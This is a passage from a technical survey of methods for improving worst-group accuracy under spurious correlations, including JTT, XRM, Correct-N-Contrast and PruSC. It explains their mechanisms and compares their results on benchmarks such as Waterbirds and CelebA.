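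$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second network. If the first network has a loss of 3 on an example and the second a loss of 1, the weight is 0.75. The output is a weight for each example and not a group. With 99.5% of the coloured digits aligned, LfF raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. It depends on the first network staying biased while the second one learns, and on how strongly $q$ enforces that bias.

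### Clusters and invariance

Even when an ERM model classifies every training image correctly, its features may separate the backgrounds. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters these features within each class and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. It improved worst-group accuracy by up to 22 points over ERM. On CelebA it remained far below group DRO with true groups, but clustering features from a separately pretrained network instead nearly closed the gap. Clustering does not single out the attribute that causes errors, so if the features vary more with pose or species than with background, the clusters may follow those instead.

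Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed a more targeted search in 2021, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL). It takes a fixed reference classifier and looks for a split of the training set that violates the invariance condition of IRM as strongly as possible. For a classifier with score $f$, the IRM penalty is

$$\sum_e\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}R_e(\alpha f)\Big|_{\alpha=1}\right)^2$$

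where $R_e$ is the average loss in part $e$ of the split. Each term measures how much that part's loss would change if the classifier became slightly more or less confident.

Suppose the reference classifier for Colored MNIST uses only colour and gives its prediction a probability of 0.85, the fraction of pooled training images whose colour agrees with the label. In a random split, the derivatives for both parts are close to zero because the confidence roughly matches the accuracy in each part. If one part contains the images whose colour agrees with the label and the other contains the rest, the derivatives are −0.26 and 1.47, and the penalty is 2.24. No other split gives a larger penalty, because both derivatives are at their extremes. The search therefore isolates the images whose colour conflicts with the label, as long as the reference classifier depends on colour.

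EIIL also depends on how long the reference model trains. If the model fits every label with near-certainty, its derivatives are close to zero in any split. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore trained the reference model for only one epoch when they ran EIIL on CelebA. On MultiNLI, they followed earlier practice and split the data by the reference model's errors, which makes the first stage similar to JTT. Wang and colleagues avoid very unequal splits by dividing the training set at the median prototype margin, which compares an example's similarity to its own class prototype with its similarity to the closest prototype of another class.

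### Mistakes on held-out data

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, reduce the effect of memorisation by checking each training example with a network that has not trained on it. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), works as follows:

1. It splits the training set into two random halves and trains one network on each.
2. During training, each network also classifies the other half. Where its prediction differs from the current label, XRM may replace the label with the prediction, and it does so more often when the network is confident.
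3. After training, it compares both networks' predictions with the original labels and flags every example that at least one network gets wrong.

With two classes, XRM replaces a label with probability $2p-1$, where $p$ is the confidence in the wrong class. This probability is 0.8 at 90% confidence and zero at 50%. XRM deliberately replaces correct labels with wrong ones to push both networks further towards the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues expected two ordinary networks to classify roughly half of the rarest group correctly, which would leave that group divided between flagged and unflagged examples. XRM then chooses its settings by the number of replaced labels, so it does not need group labels, and it takes about as long as one ERM run.

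With group DRO as the second stage, the inferred groups gave worst-group accuracies of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% for the true groups. With other training methods, the inferred groups did worse than the true ones. When Pezeshki and colleagues reweighted the groups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 82.0% with the inferred groups and 87.3% with the true ones. When they subsampled all groups to equal size, it was 77.7% with the inferred groups and 87.1% with the true ones. The inferred groups were evidently not as good as the true ones, even though group DRO performed equally well with both.

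### A few attribute labels for the whole training set

JTT uses labelled validation images only to choose settings, whereas Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), by Nam and colleagues, also uses them to train a network that predicts the attribute. SSA labels the training set with this predictor and then runs group DRO using those labels. Half of the labelled images train the predictor and the other half tune it. The predictor also trains on its own guesses for unlabelled images when their confidence exceeds a threshold. To keep a predictor from reinforcing its own guesses, SSA divides the unlabelled images into three parts and labels each part with a predictor trained on the other two.

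The threshold matters because confidence rises fastest in the common groups. In a test on CelebA with 5% of the validation labels, a fixed threshold admitted 45,897 images from the non-blond women's pseudo-group and 712 from the blond men's. SSA sets the threshold at 0.95 for the smallest group and adjusts the others so every group contributes about the same number of images, labelled and unlabelled combined. This left 501 to 716 unlabelled images per group. The accuracy of the guessed gender rose from 67.8% to 75.7% for blond men, but fell from 98.4% to 92.7% for blond women.

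At these rates, false alarms still outnumber correct detections. The data used to train this predictor had 15,240 blond women and 906 blond men. With those numbers, the pseudo-group of blond men would contain about 1,110 women and 690 men. Group DRO nevertheless reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with these predicted labels, against 88.5% with true labels. On Waterbirds, SSA reached 87.1% with labels for 5% of the validation set, about 60 images, while JTT tuned on the same number of labels reached 76.0%.

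SSA can only infer an attribute that somebody has already identified. It also takes more computation: on Waterbirds, each of its three predictors trains for about three hours before group DRO begins. With a frozen pretrained encoder, labelling each image by its nearest attribute prototype takes less computation.

### Distance to the class means

When class means contain the background, assigning examples to the nearest mean can misclassify conflicting examples. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these errors to detect such examples. Its method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), flags an example if its features are closer to another class's mean than to its own class's mean. For essentially the same two-coordinate model as in the worked example on prototypes, Li and colleagues prove that this rule separates aligned and conflicting examples perfectly if the background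 is strong enough to cause errors in that model, which requires $(2q-1)s^2>1$ for a background strength $s$ and an aligned share $q$. The rule does not detect weaker shortcuts in this model, and Li and colleagues name weak shortcuts as a limitation.

Their Waterbirds result doesn't quite fit this theory. NSF learns its correction on the balanced validation split, where $q=0.5$ and the condition cannot hold for any $s$, yet it reached 91.1% worst-group accuracy. A real ERM network probably mixes bird and background in the same features, so a strong background can move an image past the midpoint between the classes even when the class means are balanced. The balanced split also gives NSF about 600 conflicting images, compared with 240 in the training set. NSF uses no group labels, but Liu and colleagues count access to a group-balanced validation set as a form of group information.

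Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, extend the same rule to several encoders, because a shortcut that is hard to see in one network's features may be clearer in another's. Their method (CHORD) has each encoder split every class into typical examples and outliers. It then tests each split in the features of the model it is meant to correct, by learning a scale and shift for each feature that bring the two parts of a class closer together. An example counts as conflicting only if

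- it is an outlier both for the encoder that proposed the split and for the original model, and
- the correction moves it back to the mean of its own class.

CHORD then retrains the last layer and samples these examples more often when more encoders support them.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original model's features alone, 86.8% when six other encoders were added and all detected examples counted equally, and 89.1% when the examples were weighted. Replacing the six encoders' splits with random splits of the same size lowered accuracy to 75.3%, so the encoders do provide information about which images conflict. The test of each split mainly guards against poor splits. In a separate experiment with one additional encoder, it did not change the result for the original split but raised the result for a random split from 77.1% to 83.4%. Like NSF, CHORD uses the validation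 split without its group labels, so its 93.1% on Waterbirds also benefits from that split's balanced backgrounds.

### What else looks like a conflicting example

A network gets mislabelled images wrong early in training and fits them late, as it does images from rare groups, so its mistakes alone cannot show whether an image is mislabelled or from a rare group. CrossSplit, which Pezeshki and colleagues mention, treats confident held-out mistakes as evidence of a wrong label, while XRM treats nearly the same mistakes as evidence of a rare group. If 2% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, 96 images would be mislabelled, and any that JTT flagged would be repeated 100 times.

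Rare classes cause a similar confusion. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in JTT's flagged set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. Non-toxic comments appeared at less than a tenth of their usual rate for every identity. JTT had mostly found the rare class rather than comments that contradict a link between identity and toxicity. Its worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, but Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes can match group DRO on this dataset, where group DRO reached 69.9%.

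Networks learn some shortcuts only after they have learned the intended feature. In these cases, an early model mostly misclassifies images in which the intended feature is hard to recognise, so its mistakes do not reveal the shortcut. Training the first model for longer could expose the shortcut, but would also give the model time to memorise the examples that conflict with the shortcut.

Any method that divides each class in two has trouble with several attributes at once, because one split has to cover all of them. Li and colleagues tested CHORD on CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech recordings, with five definitions of the groups based on sex, race and age. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% with ERM to 67.0% with CHORD, and it improved under every definition. Five group DRO models, each trained and tested on one definition, averaged 59.2%, although Li and colleagues did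 not tune them. A single set of weights can therefore help with several attributes without identifying any of them, and they do not claim that CHORD recovers each attribute separately.

### Methods that still tune on group labels

JTT, LfF and EIIL ignore group labels during training, but their published results depend on a group-labelled validation set to choose settings. Worst-group accuracy drops sharply without it:

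| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| EIIL | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 |

The rows for LfF and JTT come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned on average validation accuracy when they had no group labels. The EIIL figures were compiled by Pezeshki and colleagues, who also report higher results without group labels for LfF (75.0% on Waterbirds and 53.0% on CelebA) and JTT (71.2% and 48.3%), though the drop in accuracy on CelebA remains large. Without group labels, all three methods fall below ERM's tuned 72.6% on Waterbirds in at least one of these comparisons.

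SSA needs group labels for fitting as well as tuning. GEORGE, XRM, NSF and CHORD can run without any, subject to the caveat about balanced validation data. Published comparisons don't always separate these categories. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT among the methods that need no group labels for validation, although the JTT results it quotes come from tuning on validation group labels.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the groups

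Methods that infer groups still need an assumption about the shortcut, however well they detect it. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, Lin and colleagues proved in 2022 that learning an invariant predictor without environment labels is impossible in general. A useful split of the data into environments must make the label independent of the environment given the invariant feature. Checking this requires knowing the invariant feature, which the method is trying to find.

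Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the result with four versions of Colored MNIST. In two of them, shape has a stable relation to the label and colour does not; in the other two, it is the reverse. The unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test. The table gives agreement with the label in the pooled training data, then test accuracy, all in percent:

| Stable feature | Shape agrees | Colour agrees | ERM | XRM + group DRO | Stable feature alone |
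|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 | 85 | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Colour | 75 | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Shape | 85 | 75 | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Colour | 85 | 75 | 75 | 40 | 75 |

The first two rows have identical pooled training distributions, and so do the last two. An algorithm given only the pooled images and labels cannot distinguish the two rows in a pair, so it cannot identify the stable feature correctly in both. XRM does well when the stable feature is shape, which is harder to learn than colour, but does worse than ERM when the stable feature is colour. Users of such a method therefore have to judge, from knowledge outside the training data, whether the feature the network learns first is the spurious one.

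## Contrasting samples across inferred groups

JTT and LfF infer which examples are conflicting and weight the training examples accordingly. Correct-N-Contrast (CnC), by Zhang and colleagues, uses this kind of inference to choose which images a contrastive loss compares. It pulls together images of the same class that appear to have different backgrounds, and pushes apart images of different classes that appear to have the same background. Plain SupCon rarely makes these comparisons on Waterbirds.

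### How Correct-N-Contrast works

CnC trains two networks, one after the other:

1. It trains an ERM network with strong regularisation or for only a few epochs, and saves a prediction $\hat y$ for every training image.
2. It starts a new network with the same architecture. For each anchor with label $y$ and saved prediction $\hat y$, it draws $M$ positives with the same label but a different prediction, and $N$ negatives with a different label but the same prediction.
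3. It trains the new network to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the SupCon loss on these pairs, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$ is the cross-entropy averaged over the images in the batch, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The saved prediction is a guess at the background. If the ERM network relies only on the shortcut, it predicts "waterbird" for exactly the birds on water. For their published results, Zhang and colleagues grouped the network's features into as many clusters as there are classes, instead of using its class predictions directly. They then matched clusters to classes in the way that gave the highest training accuracy. On Waterbirds, these clusters followed the backgrounds more closely than the class predictions did.

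CnC needs group labels for its validation images but not for its training images. Zhang and colleagues chose the ERM network with the largest gap between average and worst-group validation accuracy, since a network that relies heavily on the shortcut gives better guesses about the groups. They also used worst-group validation accuracy to tune the new network and decide when to stop training it.

Unlike Khosla and colleagues, they apply the contrastive loss directly to the encoder's features, without a projection network. A projection network would let the features keep information that the loss is meant to remove here. Adding one lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 82.4%. Training the encoder first, then freezing it and training the last layer, gave 84.0%. When the encoder kept training on the skewed data in the second step, a large gap between average and worst-group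 accuracy returned.

### One Waterbirds batch

On Waterbirds, $M$ and $N$ are both 17, $\lambda$ is 0.75 and the temperature is 0.1. Suppose the anchor is a waterbird with the saved prediction "waterbird", so it is probably on water. The batch then has 68 images:

| Images | Label | Saved prediction | Probable background | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | waterbird | waterbird | water | the anchor and 16 images like it |
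| 17 | waterbird | landbird | land | positives |
| 17 | landbird | waterbird | water | negatives |
| 17 | landbird | landbird | land | negatives for the swapped comparison |

The contrastive loss uses the batch twice. It first compares the anchor with the 17 positives and with the 17 negatives, which are landbirds on water. Then one of those positives, a waterbird on land, becomes the anchor. Its positives are the 17 waterbirds on water, and its negatives are the 17 landbirds on land. Leaving out this swapped comparison lowered worst-group accuracy to 85.2%.

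This choice of pairs makes a large difference in the earlier two-coordinate SupCon example, where the background is twice as strong as the bird and the temperature is 0.5. If every guess is right, each positive has a similarity of −0.6 to the anchor and each negative has a similarity of 0.6. The positives attract the anchor with a total weight of 0.92, the negatives repel it with the same total weight, and both effects weaken the background. In the SupCon batch with a 95% correlation, both weights were below 0.05.

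Some of the guesses are wrong. On Waterbirds, the ERM network identified the background with 94.7% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues do not report how its errors are distributed across groups, but if they fall evenly, the pseudo-group of waterbirds on land contains about 53 real ones and 56 waterbirds on water. Only about 8 of the 17 positives are then on land, and about 8 of the 17 negatives are on water. A random draw of 17 waterbirds would still have far fewer on land, less than one on average. In the two-coordinate example, the 8 real waterbirds on land attract the anchor with a combined weight of 0.45, and the 8 real landbirds on water repel it with 0.27. These weights are close to the 0.47 and 0.30 that SupCon produces when the groups are equal, so CnC can train much as it would on balanced data even when half of its pairs are wrong.

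Because each pseudo-group contributes 17 images, the cross-entropy term also trains on roughly balanced data. This balancing alone could explain part of CnC's gain, since Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% on Waterbirds by sampling the true groups equally often. Zhang and colleagues do not report a run with the same batches and $\lambda=0$. The closest evidence comes from their coloured-digit dataset, where the contrastive term does seem to help, as raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 increased worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 77.4%.

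The method also takes more computation than five ordinary training epochs, because the published algorithm builds one batch for every image whose saved prediction matches its label. Under the same assumption about errors, one epoch on Waterbirds processes about 290,000 images, 60 times the size of the dataset.

### Results on four benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, Zhang and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST with five classes of two digits each and five colours. In 99.5% of its training images, the colour is the one associated with the class; the other images have random colours. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent:

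| | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 / 20.1 | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 58.6 / 92.1 |
| JTT | 74.5 / 90.2 | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
| CnC | 77.4 / 90.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 |
| Group DRO (true groups) | 78.5 / 90.6 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | 69.8 / 89.0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these results as averages over three random seeds, although they report in their appendix that they ran CnC only once on CivilComments. On average, CnC beats JTT by 3.6 points in worst-group accuracy. Most of this gap comes from CelebA, where CnC leads by 7.3 points, while it is slightly behind on CivilComments. Its lead on Waterbirds also depends on which JTT result is used for comparison, because Liu and colleagues reported 86.7% for JTT.

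CnC comes within 1.5 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on all four datasets without using training group labels. But average accuracy falls, and on Waterbirds it is 6.4 points below ERM's. If Zhang and colleagues weight the average by training proportions, as Sagawa and colleagues did, aligned images account for 95% of it, so CnC must be less accurate than ERM on those images.

CnC's result on CivilComments is its weakest. Average accuracy drops to 81.7%, so CnC misclassifies about twice as many comments as JTT, and it does no better in the worst group. The method may suit this dataset poorly because two clusters cannot represent mentions of eight identities.

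### Which pairs matter

Plain SupCon, which chooses all pairs by class alone, had reached 62.3% in the worst group on Waterbirds and 61.5% on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions that kept CnC's positives and relaxed only the rule for negatives. The last two columns give the estimated mutual information between the features and the spurious attribute:

| Rule for negatives | Waterbirds, worst / average | CelebA, worst / average | Waterbirds, information | CelebA, information |
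|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different class, same prediction (CnC) | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 0.002 | 0.145 |
| Different class, any prediction | 82.2 / 95.6 | 79.2 / 89.5 | 0.160 | 0.238 |
| Same prediction, any class | 86.1 / 93.6 | 75.0 / 88.2 | 0.016 | 0.213 |

Positives that differ from the anchor in predicted background account for most of the improvement. With ordinary negatives, they raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. Requiring the negatives to share the anchor's prediction added another 6 and 10 points. This agrees with Robinson and colleagues' result on shared features. But changing how positives or negatives are chosen also changes the mix of images in the batch, and therefore the data for the cross-entropy term, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

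Matching images within a class appears to be essential. Zhang and colleagues compared CnC with a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains an encoder so that a separate classifier cannot identify an image's domain from its features. With the two inferred backgrounds as domains, DANN reached a worst-group accuracy of 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, well below ERM. Zhang and colleagues suspect that DANN fails because it aligns the domains without regard to class. In Waterbirds, most birds on water are waterbirds and nearly all birds on land are landbirds, so an encoder that removes information about the background also has to remove much of the information that distinguishes the classes.

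### Errors in the inferred groups

On CelebA, the ERM network identified gender with 84.0% accuracy, much lower than for the backgrounds in Waterbirds. About 6% of the blond people in the training set are men. If the errors again fall evenly, only about a quarter of the images in the pseudo-group of blond men show men, which is four times their share among all blond people. CnC still reached 88.8% despite these errors.

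Replacing the guesses with true group labels raised worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 88.5% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, from 88.8% to 89.2% on CelebA and from 77.4% to 80.6% on the coloured digits. With true labels, CnC beat group DRO by an average of 0.9 points across these three datasets. Nearly all of that difference comes from the digits, where results varied by several points between runs.

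Zhang and colleagues then added errors on purpose. Starting from the true colours of the digits, they replaced each colour label at random with a given probability and trained CnC and JTT on the result:

| Noise probability | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnC, worst-group accuracy (%) | 80.6 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 53.2 |
| JTT, worst-group accuracy (%) | 78.4 | 70.2 | 53.8 | 43.6 |

CnC lost 27 points when noise rose from zero to 25%, while JTT lost 35. Even a small percentage of noise makes this a harsh test, because only about 0.4% of the digits really have a conflicting colour. At 1% noise, about two digits are falsely flagged for every real conflict, and at 25%, about fifty are. Both methods still did far better than ERM, which scored zero. The size of CnC's advantage over JTT at 25% noise is uncertain, because each method's standard deviation is about 7 points.

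### Alignment loss and the worst group

Zhang and colleagues explain CnC's success by how closely the encoder places the groups of a class. Take two groups with the same label but different spurious attributes, with training examples $G$ and $G'$. The alignment loss between them is the average distance between their features:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(G,G') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x\in G}\sum_{x'\in G'}\|f_{\text{enc}}(x)-f_{\text{enc}}(x')\|$$

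For a class $y$ with more than two groups, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y)$ is the largest value for any pair. Their theorem uses this quantity to limit how far the worst group's expected loss in a class can exceed the class average. It makes three assumptions. The last layer stretches distances by a factor of at most $B$, the loss changes by at most $C_1$ for each unit of change in the class scores, and the loss lies between 0 and $C_2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every class then satisfies

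$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)\;\le\; B\,C_1\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y)\;+\;\max_{g}\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

where $\mathcal{G}_y$ is the set of groups in the class and $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$.

The proof has three steps.

1. Pair every training example of one group with every example of the other. The difference between the groups' average losses is then the average difference within these pairs. Two examples at distance $d$ in feature space have class scores at most $Bd$ apart, and therefore losses at most $BC_1d$ apart. Averaging over the pairs gives the first term of the bound.
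2. A group's average loss on $n_g$ examples differs by chance from its expected loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, limits this difference. Adding the limits for two groups gives at most the second term.
3. The average loss of a class is a weighted mean of its groups' losses, so the worst group cannot exceed it by more than the largest gap between two groups.

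The second term is large when a group is small. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with two groups in the class and 95% confidence, it is $\sqrt{8\log(40)/56}$, or about 0.73 times the maximum loss. For CelebA's 1,387 blond men, it is about 0.15 times the maximum. The theorem therefore guarantees very little on Waterbirds. Even if the encoder placed all waterbirds at a single point, the bound would allow the worst group's loss to exceed the class average by nearly three quarters of the maximum loss. Some of this looseness comes from the proof, since the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality, with each group's own size, gives about 0.24 on Waterbirds and 0.05 on CelebA.

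A more serious problem is that Hoeffding's inequality requires a model chosen independently of the examples, but the network was trained on these examples. The alignment loss can therefore be low on the training images and high on new ones, as with class collapse. The argument is sound for held-out images, and Zhang and colleagues measured their reported alignment losses on the test set. That set contains 642 waterbirds on land, which makes the second term 0.21.

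The theorem does explain why similar features lead to similar losses. If the groups of a class lie close together and the last layer does not magnify the distance between them, its outputs for those groups cannot differ much. But the losses can be equal and still high. For example, an encoder that maps every image to the same point has an alignment loss of zero and cannot classify anything. Zhang and colleagues' extension to all classes therefore adds the overall average loss, divided by the share of the rarest class. On Waterbirds, where waterbirds are 23% of the data, this multiplies the average loss by 4.3.

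The alignment loss also depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature halves the loss, but the last layer can compensate by doubling its weights, which leaves the predictions and the bound unchanged. This may explain why results got worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the alignment loss itself. On Waterbirds, the alignment loss fell from 0.602 to 0.216, but the information about the background rose from 0.002 to 0.327 and the information about the class fell from 0.356 to 0.252. Their table gives this version a worst-group accuracy above its average, which is impossible, so the two columns are probably swapped. If so, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, about six points below CnC. Unlike a contrastive loss, the alignment loss also has no negatives to push the classes apart.

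When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the correlation between digits and colours, ERM's alignment loss rose as its worst-group accuracy fell. Alignment loss tracked accuracy less closely across sampling rules. On Waterbirds, choosing negatives by prediction alone gave a higher alignment loss than choosing them by class alone (0.667 against 0.622) but also a higher worst-group accuracy. Plain SupCon's alignment loss was only slightly higher still, at 0.693, but its accuracy was more than 20 points lower. Ranking the four rules by how much information their representations held about the background matched their ranking by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but the equivalent ranking did not match on CelebA.

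The bound also leaves out the direction in which the features differ. In the two-coordinate example, a waterbird on water at $(1,2)$ and a waterbird on land at $(1,-2)$ are four units apart. A last layer that uses only the first coordinate gives both the same score, so the distance does no harm. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, include this direction in their own analysis. In the usual case, where the rare groups do worst, they derive a worst-group error of

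$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\| - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function and $\beta$ the weights of the last layer. The vector $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the average difference between the mean features of the same class on different backgrounds, and $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ the average difference between classes on the same background. The correlations measure how far the last layer's weights point in each direction, and the lengths take the spread of the features into account.

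By this formula, the error from a shortcut can be reduced either by training that shrinks $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, as CnC tries to do, or by a last layer that ignores it. Park and colleagues penalise the product of $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ and the last layer's weights, and reward the corresponding product for the core features. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, but it needs a group label for every training image. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also refers to the true groups, and they leave open how much alignment CnC guarantees when the groups are inferred.

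### Clusters and subnetworks

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) starts from a fully trained ERM network and uses no group labels, even for validation. Because such a network makes few mistakes on the training set, the method clusters its features, as GEORGE does, but without first separating the classes. On CelebA, labelling each of eight clusters by its most common gender gave the right label for 97.3% of the images, although the network was trained only to predict hair colour.

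The PruSC method draws positives of the anchor's class from other clusters, and negatives of any class from the anchor's own cluster. The contrastive loss therefore breaks up clusters, even when this separates images with the same label.

PruSC applies this loss to choose which of the network's weights to keep:

1. It builds a class-balanced subset of about 10% of the training data. The subset includes every image that lies in a cluster dominated by another class, and the other images come in equal numbers from the remaining clusters.
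2. It freezes all weights and gives each one a trainable score for whether to keep it. The scores minimise the sum of the cross-entropy, the contrastive loss and a penalty on the total score, so a weight needs to be useful to stay.
3. It removes the weights with low scores, about half of them, and fine-tunes the remaining subnetwork on the balanced subset for a few epochs with cross-entropy.

The table gives worst-group accuracy over five runs. The task in the ISIC dataset is to recognise cancer in skin images. Nearly half of the benign training images show coloured patches on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To measure accuracy on the missing group, Le and colleagues added patches to malignant images.

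| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | New last layer, same subset | PruSC | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7 | 67.7 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| ISIC | 34.4 | 48.8 | 75.1 | 59.0 |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 75.5 | 82.5 | 87.0 |

The ISIC result is notable because PruSC never trained on a malignant image with a patch, while group DRO received artificial ones. On Waterbirds, PruSC gained less than eight points over ERM, though it could not be tuned on the balanced validation set that helps CnC.

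Comparisons with CnC need care because Le and colleagues credit it with 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, which are the figures Zhang and colleagues report for group DRO. Le and colleagues also seem to use different training data for CelebA. They list 74,560 images, including 1,102 of blond men, and both counts are lower than in the standard training set.

To find out which parts of PruSC matter, they removed them one at a time on CelebA, using a smaller network whose ERM version had a worst-group accuracy of 50.2%:

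| Version | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| Pruning without the contrastive loss | 41.8 | 91.5 |
| No fine-tuning after pruning | 43.7 | 89.6 |
| Contrastive loss in fine-tuning too | 67.7 | 83.7 |
| No pruning, whole network fine-tuned | 78.9 | 87.9 |
| No pruning, only the last layer fine-tuned | 79.5 | 83.8 |

Fine-tuning only the last layer on the balanced subset gives 29 of the 39 points that PruSC gains over ERM, and contrastive pruning adds the other 10. Keeping the contrastive loss during fine-tuning hurts performance, perhaps because the subset is too small to reshape the features and train the classifier at the same time. Pruning with cross-entropy alone and then fine-tuning on the balanced subset gave 41.8%, far below fine-tuning the unpruned network on the same images. This result is hard to explain, but pruning for accuracy may have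 removed the weights that the network needs to recognise hair colour without relying on gender.

Le and colleagues also replaced their clusters with other groupings. Worst-group accuracy was 84.8% with true gender labels and 64.9% when images were split by whether an early ERM network classified them correctly. The lower figure does not test CnC's pairs, because the split selects different negatives. If the anchor is a correctly classified waterbird on water, CnC contrasts it with landbirds that the network mistook for waterbirds, which are mostly on water too. Splitting by correctness instead draws negatives from the correctly classified images, where the landbirds are mostly on land, so the background is enough to tell them from the anchor.

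On CelebA, requiring negatives to come from another class improved CnC's results but worsened PruSC's. Le and colleagues point out that about 97% of the images in PruSC's clusters come from the dominant class, so many clusters contain too few images of another class to serve as negatives. CnC uses only as many clusters as classes, and its clusters follow the spurious attribute, so they contain more images of both classes.

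Because PruSC does not target a particular attribute, Le and colleagues checked six on CelebA, including gender, beards and make-up. For all six, PruSC was more accurate than ERM on the rarest group. For beards, accuracy on that group rose from 42.3% to 92.1%. But when they divided the images by age, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% with ERM to 82.0% with PruSC, because PruSC was less accurate on older people without blond hair.

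## Contrastive training on top of frozen pretrained encoders

CnC trains two networks in full, and PruSC prunes and fine-tunes one. It takes less compute to freeze a large pretrained encoder and train only a small network on its features. Most of the work below uses CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Despite CLIP's broad training, a classifier fitted to its features can still rely on the shortcut. Nadir and colleagues' logistic regression (a linear classifier) on CLIP features classified 89.0% of the Waterbirds test images correctly but only 58.1% of the worst group, slightly below the worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained ResNet-50. Its average accuracy is the usual 97% when the groups are weighted by their proportions in the training set.

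### What the frozen features contain

Such a failure could mean that the features carry too little information about the bird, or that the classifier uses that information poorly. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tested both explanations on a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. A linear classifier on its features had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. The same kind of classifier reached 82.9% when fitted to images with balanced backgrounds, taken from the test set by cross-validation. The features therefore contained enough information to recover most of the missing accuracy. *HSFM* (2026) also starts from the view that the fault often lies in the classifier rather than the features.

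The background is hard to remove because some of the same features encode both it and the bird. Darbinyan and colleagues ranked the features by how much they respond to bird pixels compared with background pixels. Keeping only the top 100 raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%. They then used group labels to learn a linear transformation that splits the features into class, background and remaining components. A classifier using only the class component reached 78.7%, so a linear transformation of frozen features can separate much of the class information from the background.

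Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give a general form of the argument that keeping the weights small favours a strong background. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along direction $k$, and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance one. The usual penalty on squared weights then equals

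$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

and is smallest for directions with a large variance, such as a strong background. Whitening rescales the features so that every direction has variance one, which removes this preference without any group labels.

Whitening the features of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features. Standardising, which rescales each coordinate separately and leaves coordinates correlated, lowered it by about 10 points, to 23.6 points below whitening. On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference, perhaps because negation words do not correspond to high-variance directions. Preprocessing can therefore change the accuracy of a frozen-encoder baseline by as much as many published methods gain over it.

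### Contrastive adapters

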